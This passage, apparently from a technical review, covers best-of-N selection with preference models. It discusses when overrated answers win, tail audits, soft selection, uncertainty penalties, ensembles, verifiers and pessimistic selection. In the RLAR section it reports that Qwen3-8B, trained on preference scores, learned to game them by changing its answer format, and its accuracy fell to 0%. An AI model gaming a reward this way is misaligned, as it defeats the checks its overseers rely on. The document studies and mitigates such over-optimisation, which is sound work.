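The wrong programs that scored highest looked more professional than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, more often had valid syntax and a description of what the function does, and contained fewer worked examples. This fits another result from PPE, where a scorer based only on length picked the correct program in 31% of pairs. Longer answers to programming prompts in this set were usually wrong, so a preference for length that does little harm elsewhere could do more harm here. But Gui and colleagues compared existing answers without changing one feature at a time, so they can't say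 which feature raised the scores.

The danger also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess was +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five preference models, the tail excess was also positive with some language models and negative with others. A preference model that has passed a test with one language model may therefore need retesting when the developer switches language models or adds experts to a pool.

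How well InternLM2-7B performed depended heavily on its use. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, Arena users rated the language model trained with its choices 1204, compared with 1178 for the same model without that training. In the experiment on individual tastes, it selected better answers than the other five preference models, but in programming it caused the largest loss of any preference model.

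### A change of input format

A preference model can also fail because of how a system presents answers to it. Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Two preference models, Tulu-3 8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, scored the same answers in four formats. One format presented the problem and the answer as a normal conversation, and another included only the answer. The other two kept the conversation layout but replaced the problem, one with the words "[Question omitted]" and the other with a different problem.

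| What the model saw | Tulu: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu: best N | Tulu: fall by N = 256 | Skywork: pairs ranked correctly | Skywork: best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.005 | 81.2% | 256 |
| Answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 0.060 | 79.9% | 256 |
| Problem omitted | 69.8% | 96 | 0.008 | 79.2% | 256 |
| Wrong problem | 61.3% | 16 | 0.010 | 63.9% | 8 |

With the answer alone, Tulu's best N fell from 64 to 4, and by N = 256 the share of correct answers was six points below its peak. That drop was the only statistically significant one in the table. The language model, the answers and the preference model were all the same, so the format must have caused the drop.

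It's less clear what about the answer-only format was responsible. Tulu did almost as well with "[Question omitted]" as with the real problem, so the missing problem doesn't seem to explain the result. The answer-only format also presented the answer as a message from the user, whereas preference models normally see it as the assistant's reply. That may have confused Tulu, but the researchers didn't test it with a format that shows the problem and still puts the answer in the user's message.

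Length doesn't explain the failure either. Tulu's favourite answers in the answer-only format were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to state a final result. The same format caused no significant fall on the easier problems of GSM8K with any of the four preference models tested there. A developer's test is therefore informative only if it uses exactly the same input format as the finished system.

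### An audit of the upper tail

Gui and colleagues turned their measurement into a procedure for deciding how many candidates a system should draw:

1. Collect prompts like those the system will receive. Have the language model write a set of answers to each one, and score them with the preference model.
2. Label every answer as correct or incorrect.
3. Split the prompts into two halves. On one half, calculate the tail excess.
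4. If it is positive, leave N as planned. If it is negative, find the N that gives the most correct answers on this half, and make that the cap.
5. Test the cap on the other half, which played no part in choosing it.

The fourth step doesn't require new answers for each N. If a set contains $m$ answers and $c_j$ is the share of prompts on which the answer ranked $j$ from the bottom is correct, the expected result of best-of-N is

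$$V(N) = \sum_{j=N}^{m} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{m}{N}} \, c_j$$

The fraction is the probability that the answer at rank $j$ is the highest of N answers drawn at random from the set. Suppose there are four answers per prompt, and the shares correct from the lowest score to the highest are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5:

| N | Weights on the four ranks | Expected share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.53 |
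| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 |

The top-ranked answers are correct slightly less often than the average answer, so the audit would flag this preference model, and the cap would be 2. If the other half of the prompts gave similar numbers, the cap would raise the share of correct answers from 0.50 to 0.62.

The second half serves as a check because, with eight values of N to choose from, one will often look best by chance, and its gain on the prompts used to choose it will look larger than it really is.

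The researchers ran the audit twice on each of the 65 pairings, swapping the halves. In nine of the 130 runs, eight in programming and one in science questions, a cap clearly improved results on the second half. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the tail excess on the first half predicted these nine cases. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the cap helped looked riskier by this measure than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

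The tail excess reached 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972, a difference that could easily be chance. The small gap is less surprising given the table of the six failures, where the preference models were also poor at ranking pairs in general. Rejecting every preference model with an accuracy near or below 50% on programming would have avoided most of the damage.

Ranking accuracy can miss a failure limited to the top scores. In one of the simulations described earlier, a preference model ranked 83% of pairs correctly but still did harm at large N. None of the 65 real pairings showed this pattern, so the audit's main theoretical advantage has not yet mattered in practice. The audit is still useful because it gives a value of N at which to stop, while ranking accuracy can only suggest that a preference model is risky.

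Predicting a preference model's failures before it is used requires labels. The researchers also tried to predict them without labels, from the spread of the highest scores, but this gave an AUC of 0.355, which is worse than guessing. The scores alone don't distinguish an excellent answer from an overrated one.

Compared with always drawing 32 candidates, the cap raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.092 in the six pairings with a negative tail. It made no difference in the other 59, so the average gain over all 65 was 0.0085. After a correction for the number of tests, the gain was statistically significant in four pairings, those with Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B, Nemotron-340B and Eurus-7B. For the first three, the best number of candidates was 1, which means not using the preference model for programming at all.

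### What the audit can miss

The 32-answer sets date from 2024. Llama-3-8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and the 13 preference models date from about the same time. Both kinds of model have improved a great deal since, so the share of failures, six in 65, is weak evidence about how often current systems fail.

Gui and colleagues did test three preference models from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on mathematics. Given the problem and the answer in the normal format, none showed a statistically significant fall by N = 256. These are their results:

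| Preference model | MATH-500: best N | MATH-500: fall by 256 | GSM8K: best N | GSM8K: fall by 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 1B | 24 | 0.005 | 12 | 0.007 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 160 | 0.001 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 256 | – | 24 | 0.003 |

Candidates beyond the first few dozen mostly wasted computation but did little harm. This is encouraging, but the older preference models had no negative tails in mathematics either, and the researchers didn't test the newer ones on programming, where the failures had occurred.

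Labelling takes a lot of work when a program can't do it. PPE has about 512 prompts per task and 32 answers per prompt, or about 16,000 answers to label for each task. A developer who only wants to measure the tail excess could avoid most of this work by labelling the top four answers and a few random ones for each prompt. Choosing a cap requires labels further down the ranking.

The audit also can't show how selection will perform with more candidates than it uses, because a flaw found only in rare, top-scoring answers has little effect while the number of candidates, N, is small. If one answer in 1,000 has such a flaw, best-of-32 selects a flawed answer only about 3% of the time, which is easy to miss in a few hundred prompts. Gui and colleagues proved that, whatever the results up to some N, a flaw can exist that changes them by an arbitrarily small amount and still removes the whole benefit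 of selection at larger N. A developer who plans to draw 1,000 candidates therefore has to test with about 1,000.

### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

When no program can check the answers, a developer may want to know how much people would notice the benefit of selecting among them. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proposes a way to forecast this from a few hundred answers, each with at least two human ratings. In the paper's example, a developer with 300 rated answers is deciding whether to generate 1,000 more and favour those with high scores.

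Their method, PACE, predicts the average gain in human ratings from two numbers:

$$\text{gain} \approx A \sqrt{K} + B K$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence, the measure of selection strength introduced earlier. $A$ depends on how closely the scores follow human ratings:

$$A = \sqrt{2} \times \text{correlation} \times \text{standard deviation of the human ratings}$$

$B$ describes how the benefit curves as selection gets stronger. It is usually negative when the highest-scoring answers are worse than the overall correlation suggests. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, $A$ is 0.57. At $K$ = 0.10, the first term gives a gain of 0.18. If $B$ is −0.3, the second term lowers this to 0.15.

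Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to their gold scores, with $a$ and $-b$ in place of $A$ and $B$, but they had to run the selection and measure the results to find their constants. Choi and colleagues calculate $A$ and $B$ in advance from answers that people have already rated.

The ratings have to be repeated because a single rating is noisy, and the noise especially affects $B$. On SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, adding a second expert rating reduced the average error in $B$ from 0.062 to 0.043.

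The researchers calculated the two numbers from 30% of the answers in each collection and tested the forecast on the rest. On SummEval, one person's ratings served as the score and the other raters' ratings served as the true quality. The average gain at $K$ = 0.10 was 0.215, and the forecast was off by 0.017 with $B$ and 0.031 without it. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average gain was 0.068, and the forecast was off by 0.012 with $B$ and 0.017 without it. More flexible statistical methods did about as well with the same information, so PACE's main advantage is that it is simple to calculate and interpret.

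The forecast applies only to very gentle selection. Choi and colleagues checked it up to a divergence of $K$ = 0.10, and best-of-2 already has a divergence of 0.19. Only four of the 2,101 best-of-N settings they examined fell within the checked range. A system that used best-of-2 half of the time and otherwise returned a random answer would also fall within it, with a divergence of about 0.04. PACE therefore can't forecast the over-optimisation that appears with dozens or thousands of candidates. A negative $B$ shows that the gain is starting to level off, but not that it will later become a loss.

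The main tests also differ from best-of-N because they give more weight to high-scoring answers across the whole collection, rather than choosing among answers to the same prompt. If a preference model scores answers to easy prompts higher, those answers get more weight, and the average human rating can rise even if the model can't tell a good answer to a given prompt from a bad one.

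## What limits the damage when the preference model is wrong?

A developer who finds that a preference model overrates some answers can limit the number of candidates or, if one expert's style is the problem, adjust that expert's scores. Without changing the preference model, the system can also favor the top-scoring answer less strongly, lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, use several preference models, or check the answers by other means. Each of these remedies has a drawback when the original score was right.

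### Choosing less sharply

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring candidate however small its lead. Soft best-of-N picks at random instead, with better odds for higher scores. If candidate $i$ has score $s_i$, the chance of choosing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the sharpness. At zero every candidate has the same chance, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches best-of-N. Here are four candidates:

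| Candidate | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 25% | 56% | 82% | 100% |
| B | 1.5 | 25% | 34% | 18% | 0% |
| C | 0.0 | 25% | 8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| D | −1.0 | 25% | 3% | 0.01% | 0% |

Suppose B, C and D have true qualities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If A is overrated and has a true quality of only 0.3, best-of-4 gives 0.30, while soft best-of-N with $\lambda$ = 1 averages 0.48. If A is the best, with a quality of 0.9, best-of-4 gives 0.90 and the soft rule averages 0.82. The soft rule therefore gives better answers on average only if A is overrated in more than about 32% of such cases.

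The result depends on the gaps between scores, as it does with ZOOTER's softmax, so a preference model that exaggerates those gaps reduces the protection.

Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to find the best $\lambda$. It needs a set of answers with both a preference score and a measure of true quality, such as grades from people or from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune replaces each score with the share of answers it beats, which gives each answer a rank between 0 and 1. It then looks for the $\lambda$ at which

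$$\text{Cov}_\lambda(\text{true quality}, \text{rank}) = 0$$

where the covariance is taken over the answers that soft best-of-N would choose. If it is positive, the higher-ranked of these answers are still better on average, and sharper selection would help. If it is negative, selection is already too sharp. A similar condition gives the best N for ordinary best-of-N.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score misleading for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a tuned $\lambda$ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-N. With trained preference models, soft best-of-N reached the peak quality without the decline that followed in best-of-N. When higher scores consistently meant lower true quality, the best $\lambda$ was zero, which ignores the preference model.

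So tuning $\lambda$ mostly recovers quality that a smaller N would also have reached, and the system still has to generate all N candidates. A developer who has the labels for HedgeTune can often save computation by lowering N instead. HedgeTune also relies on quality having a single peak. Gui and colleagues showed that quality under best-of-N can have several peaks, so the setting HedgeTune finds may not be the best one.

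A single $\lambda$ treats every prompt alike. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the rule to each prompt, and need no quality labels to do so. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and look at the $K$ highest, where $K$ is about the square root of N. With $r_{(i)}$ as the $i$-th highest score, they calculate

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}$$

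This number is large when the top scores are close to the maximum possible score. With 16 candidates and top scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.80, $\kappa$ is 1.32. With top scores of 0.70, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66 and 0.65, it is 0.08. Hsu and colleagues call many scores near the maximum a "heavy tail", which is different from the heavy-tailed scoring errors discussed earlier.

The value of $\kappa$ then determines the shape of the selection rule:

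$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \kappa_0} \qquad \text{weight} = \left(1 + (\alpha - 1) \lambda r\right)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 1, this is soft best-of-N. When $\alpha$ is close to 2, the weight rises linearly with the score, which favors high-scoring answers much less. Soft best-of-N with $\lambda$ = 10 makes an answer that scores 0.9 about 55 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5. With $\alpha$ = 2 it is never more than 1.8 times as likely, however large $\lambda$ is, and with $\alpha$ = 1.5 the limit is 3.2 times. Half of the prompts in the main experiments got an $\alpha$ above 1.5, because $\kappa_0$ was the median $\kappa$ over all prompts.

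The reasoning is that when many answers score high, finding one is easy, so the greater danger is favoring an answer for a small, unreliable lead in score. When high scores are rare, it takes strong selection to find them.

Hsu and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three small language models, four preference models and up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically improved and then declined. The straight-line rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher quality than the straight-line rule and did not decline.

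The estimate of $\kappa$ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and many systems draw fewer. A more basic weakness is that it comes from the scores alone. If high scores are rare because only a rare flaw earns them, Best-of-Tails will favor high scores more strongly when it should favor them less. Gui and colleagues tried to predict failures with a different measure, the spread of the highest scores, and did worse than guessing, which is a reason to doubt $\kappa$ too.

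### Marking down unfamiliar answers

A preference model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore lower the score of an answer that looks unfamiliar. Their method, called caution, works as follows:

1. The language model answers a set of training prompts. Nobody has to label the answers.
2. The preference model reads each answer, and the researchers record its internal activity at one layer as a list of numbers.
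3. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers from the prompt and the answer.
4. In use, both networks read each candidate. The predictor tends to be accurate on answers like its training examples and inaccurate on others, so its squared error, $e$, measures how unfamiliar the candidate is.
5. The system returns the candidate with the highest value of $s - w e$, where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty.

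If A scores 2.0 with an error of 2.5, and B scores 1.5 with an error of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 on the error lowers A to 0.75 and B to 1.4, so B is chosen. Computing the error takes roughly as much computation as scoring each candidate a second time, and the score and the error can be computed in parallel.

Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers per question and scored them with a preference model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K and then also tried it on MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N for each method and at N = 512:

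| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (best-of-N) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Score with penalty (caution) | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

With 512 candidates on GSM8K, caution beat ordinary best-of-N by 9.6 points. With the best N for each method, the gap was only 3.3 points.

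More surprisingly, the last row shows that choosing the most familiar answer, without using its score, did almost as well as caution on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. On BigBench-Hard, the preference model was so misleading that accuracy with 512 candidates fell to 1.7%, and the penalty recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Familiarity probably works on GSM8K because the language model's typical answer to such problems is right. Format may also contribute. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker, and Yu and colleagues show a wrong answer that left the marker out. It scored highly at first, then dropped almost to the bottom once they applied the penalty. A short program could have caught the missing marker.

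If a language model usually makes the same mistake, that mistake is the familiar answer, so penalising unfamiliar answers will favour it. The penalty will also tend to rule out unusually good answers. In a pool of experts, a predictor trained on one expert's answers could treat the others' styles as unfamiliar, which would introduce a new bias.

Raising the penalty's share of the total weight from 20% to 80% increased accuracy from 72.5% to 81.0% in a separate test on GSM8K with 512 candidates. The predictor also has to be limited. Larger predictors reproduced the preference model's activity more accurately but selected worse answers, because they were accurate on unfamiliar answers too. Preference models that estimate their own uncertainty, like those in RewardUQ, could supply a similar penalty.

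### Consulting several preference models

One preference model's mistake may not be another's. A system can score each candidate with several models and use the average, or use the lowest score, which is more cautious. Here are invented scores from three models:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, overrated by one model | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.2 |
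| Wrong, overrated by all three | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.77 | 1.6 |

Taking the lowest score ranks the second answer below the correct one, but averaging still ranks it above. Neither rule ranks the third answer below the correct one. The models' scores also need a common scale, or the model with the widest gaps between its scores has the most influence on the average. Taking the lowest score requires both a common scale and a common zero.

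Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues studied such ensembles in 2023. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that ensembles make scoring more robust but require training and maintaining several large models.

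Shared errors set the limit. If each model's errors have variance $v$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$v \left( \rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{k} \right)$$

Averaging the scores of ten preference models reduces the error variance to a tenth of a single model's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten models reduces the variance only to 64%, and no number of models can bring it below 60%. High correlations are plausible because many preference models learn from similar comparisons and start from the same few base models.

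Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, found that averaging can even make selection worse. They took about 400 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three flawed ones, and the 50 highest-ranked preference models on its leaderboard:

| Method | Prompts passed |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.2% |
| Average of the top 2 models | 87.4% |
| Average of the top 10 | 77.9% |
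| Average of all 50 | 51.5% |
| A random model for each prompt | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.1 chooses a model for each prompt | 90.4% |
| A perfect choice for each prompt | 93.5% |

Averaging all 50 models did far worse than picking one at random, so the weaker models' mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues seem to have averaged raw scores, which gives the most weight to models with wide gaps between their scores. Their test also required the good answer to get more than 0.5 after a softmax over the four scores, not just to rank first. If the flawed answers scored equally, the good one had to lead them by at least 1.1 points. Averaging can shrink the lead below that level without changing the order, which fails the test even though best-of-4 would still pick the good answer. The figures therefore probably overstate how much averaging harms best-of-N.

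Choosing a suitable preference model for each prompt worked better. GPT-5.1 read the prompt, the answers and a description of each preference model, and the models it chose passed 13 more prompts than the best single model did. Nearly all of the gain came from factual questions, mathematics and precise instructions. The method requires a call to a strong language model for every prompt, although only one preference model then has to run. It also relies on developers' descriptions of their models, which can be out of date or exaggerated. None of the 50 models passed the remaining 6.5% of prompts, so no way of choosing among them could have helped there.

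### Evidence from outside the score

An independent check can catch a mistake that every preference model misses. Besides finding preference models, RLAR's agent writes checking programs for mathematics and code. One program might extract the final answer and compare it with a known one, and another might run the proposed code on test cases.

Feng and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen3-8B, which scored 32% on GSM8K before training. Training on the scores of any of three preference models reduced this to 0%, because Qwen3-8B learned to write every final answer in the format of a different benchmark and the preference models did not penalise this. Training with RLAR's mixture of checks and preference models raised the score to 93.7%.

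An imperfect check can still help. Suppose 20% of the candidate programs are correct, and the tests pass all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Then 83% of the programs that pass are correct. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes, but cannot raise that 83%. A preference score can then help choose among the programs that passed.

When answers end in a number or a multiple-choice option, the system can also return the most common final answer. This needs no preference model, but it fails when most candidates share a mistake, and in Farmanfarmaian's experiment it rarely worked when only one candidate was correct. Essays and advice are rarely similar enough for a system to count them as the same answer.

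A language model can also act as a verifier that works through each solution. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, built one for mathematics from Qwen3-4B. It checks a solution in two directions:

- The forward check starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the one before.
- The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets every condition in the problem.

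In both directions, the verifier plans its checks, carries them out, and gives a verdict of true or false. It can run Python code as it works. The score is the probability it gives to "true". The researchers first trained it on 15,000 examples of successful checking, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each selector chose from 128 candidates. Gaokao2023 is a set of Chinese university entrance problems:

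| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Gaokao2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier with tools (4 billion parameters) | 93.3 | 79.0 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B reasoning in text only | 92.2 | 72.4 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores each step | 95.4 | 70.2 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, an ordinary preference model | 91.5 | 55.4 | 44.4 | 40.0 |

On MATH-500, the small verifier beat a preference model with about 17 times as many parameters by 23.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 17 of those points just by reasoning about each solution, and the tools and special training added the rest. The step-by-step scorer did better on the easy GSM8K problems. The lead on AIME is less certain than it looks, because the top two selectors differ by only two problems out of 30.

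The verifier's score on MATH-500 also rose with more candidates, from 73.8% with 32 to 79.0% with 128, while the large preference model stayed at about 55%. But checking 128 candidates in both directions takes 256 runs, each with several rounds of reasoning and code. An ordinary preference model needs 128 short runs.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) points out that most real requests have no direct check. A program can check the arithmetic in a business plan but not whether the plan is persuasive. For such requests the system depends on a learned or prompted judgement, and how it uses the scores matters most for limiting the damage.

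### Is best-of-N itself at fault?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that part of the problem is the selection rule. They compare best-of-N with a target, such as an imagined better language model, and ask how far the expected quality of the selected answer can fall short of it. Two quantities determine this. One is $\varepsilon$, the typical size of the scoring error: the square root of the average squared error over the language model's usual answers. The other is $C$, which measures how much likelier the target is to give its answers than the language model is. Without constants and logarithms, their limit is

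$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon \sqrt{N}$$

The first term is the risk that none of the candidates is good enough, which falls as N grows. The second is the risk of choosing an overrated answer, which rises with N. For example, if one answer in 10,000 scores a full point too high and the preference model is right about all the others, the average squared error is only 1/10,000, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. But with 10,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and best-of-N may well choose it. The formula gives a possible loss of 0.01 × 100, or one full point.

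With $C$ = 10 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the limit on best-of-N's shortfall is lowest at about 160 candidates, where it is 0.19. By the same rough calculation, the best possible method can guarantee a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon \sqrt{C}$, or about 0.03. A better preference model widens the relative gap, because the best possible guarantee shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while best-of-N's shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N does have this weakness in the worst case, so the gap is not a result of loose calculation.

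The difficulty is that N controls both risks at once. Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, controls the second with a separate constant, $\beta$. Each answer gets the weight

$$\text{weight} = \max\left(0, \frac{s - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

and the system picks at random in proportion to the weights. It sets the cutoff $\tau$ so that the average weight is 1. For the four candidates at the start of this section, $\beta$ = 0.25 gives a cutoff of 1.25, so A has a 75% chance, B has 25%, and C and D have none. A larger $\beta$ would lower the cutoff and spread the choice more widely. With $\beta$ fixed, more candidates make the cutoff more accurate without making selection ever sharper, so the guarantee holds however large N becomes. The ideal $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a developer doesn't know.

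The straight-line rule that Hsu and colleagues describe comes from this rule but has no cutoff, so weak answers keep some chance of winning. The straight-line rule levels off early, which may not be true of the original.

Huang and colleagues tested their rule with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, using four preference models and three benchmarks. With 8,192 candidates, pessimism did better than best-of-N in 8 of the 12 comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The difference was clearest on GSM8K with the weakest preference model, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% and pessimism raised it by 0.9%. The setup gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ but kept N fixed. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly gave better results, or the same results with fewer candidates.

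Sriraman and Block, the second of whom also worked on the earlier paper, judge best-of-N more favourably because they measure success differently. They use the win rate, which is the chance that the selected answer is better than a random answer from the language model, with a tie counting as half. They also measure the preference model's error differently, as the share of typical pairs of answers that it puts in the wrong order. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-N with the right N is within a logarithmic factor of the best any method can do. Pessimism's shortfall, however, can be arbitrarily many times larger than that of a simpler rule.

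Returning the highest-scoring of N candidates causes over-optimisation when N is too large. One remedy is to keep the top $N/M$ candidates by score and return one of them at random. With $M$ = 10, the system returns the best candidate when N is 10, and a random one of the top 100 when N is 1,000. Drawing more candidates then estimates the top tenth more accurately without pushing the choice towards more extreme scores.

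The earlier example with a badly overrated top 2% shows how this helps. Best-of-5 reached a quality of 0.64 there, but best-of-128 fell to 0.24. With many candidates, a random pick from the top half gives 0.68 and one from the top tenth gives 0.60. The rule removes the harm from a large $N$, but the developer still has to avoid making $M$ too large, since a pick from the top 2% gives only 0.20.

The two papers are consistent because the win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another. Suppose 99% of a language model's answers are ordinary, with a quality of at most 0.10, and 1% are exceptional, with a quality of 1. A method that always returns the best ordinary answer wins 99% of comparisons, and one that always returns an exceptional answer wins 99.5%, but the second method's expected quality is ten times as high. The cases in which best-of-N does badly by expected quality depend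 on rare answers like these, which hardly affect the win rate.

When every answer is simply right or wrong, the disagreement disappears. If a random answer is right with probability $p$ and the selected one with probability $q$, the win rate is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{q - p}{2}$$

so the method with the highest accuracy also has the highest win rate. This helps explain why pessimism gained so little in the experiments, which all used questions with right and wrong answers.

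For open-ended requests, whether the win rate is a good enough measure depends on the use. It is often all a developer can measure, because comparisons show which answer people prefer but not by how much. It may be enough for casual conversation, but medical advice with a dangerous error counts as one loss, the same as advice that is slightly less clear than the alternative.
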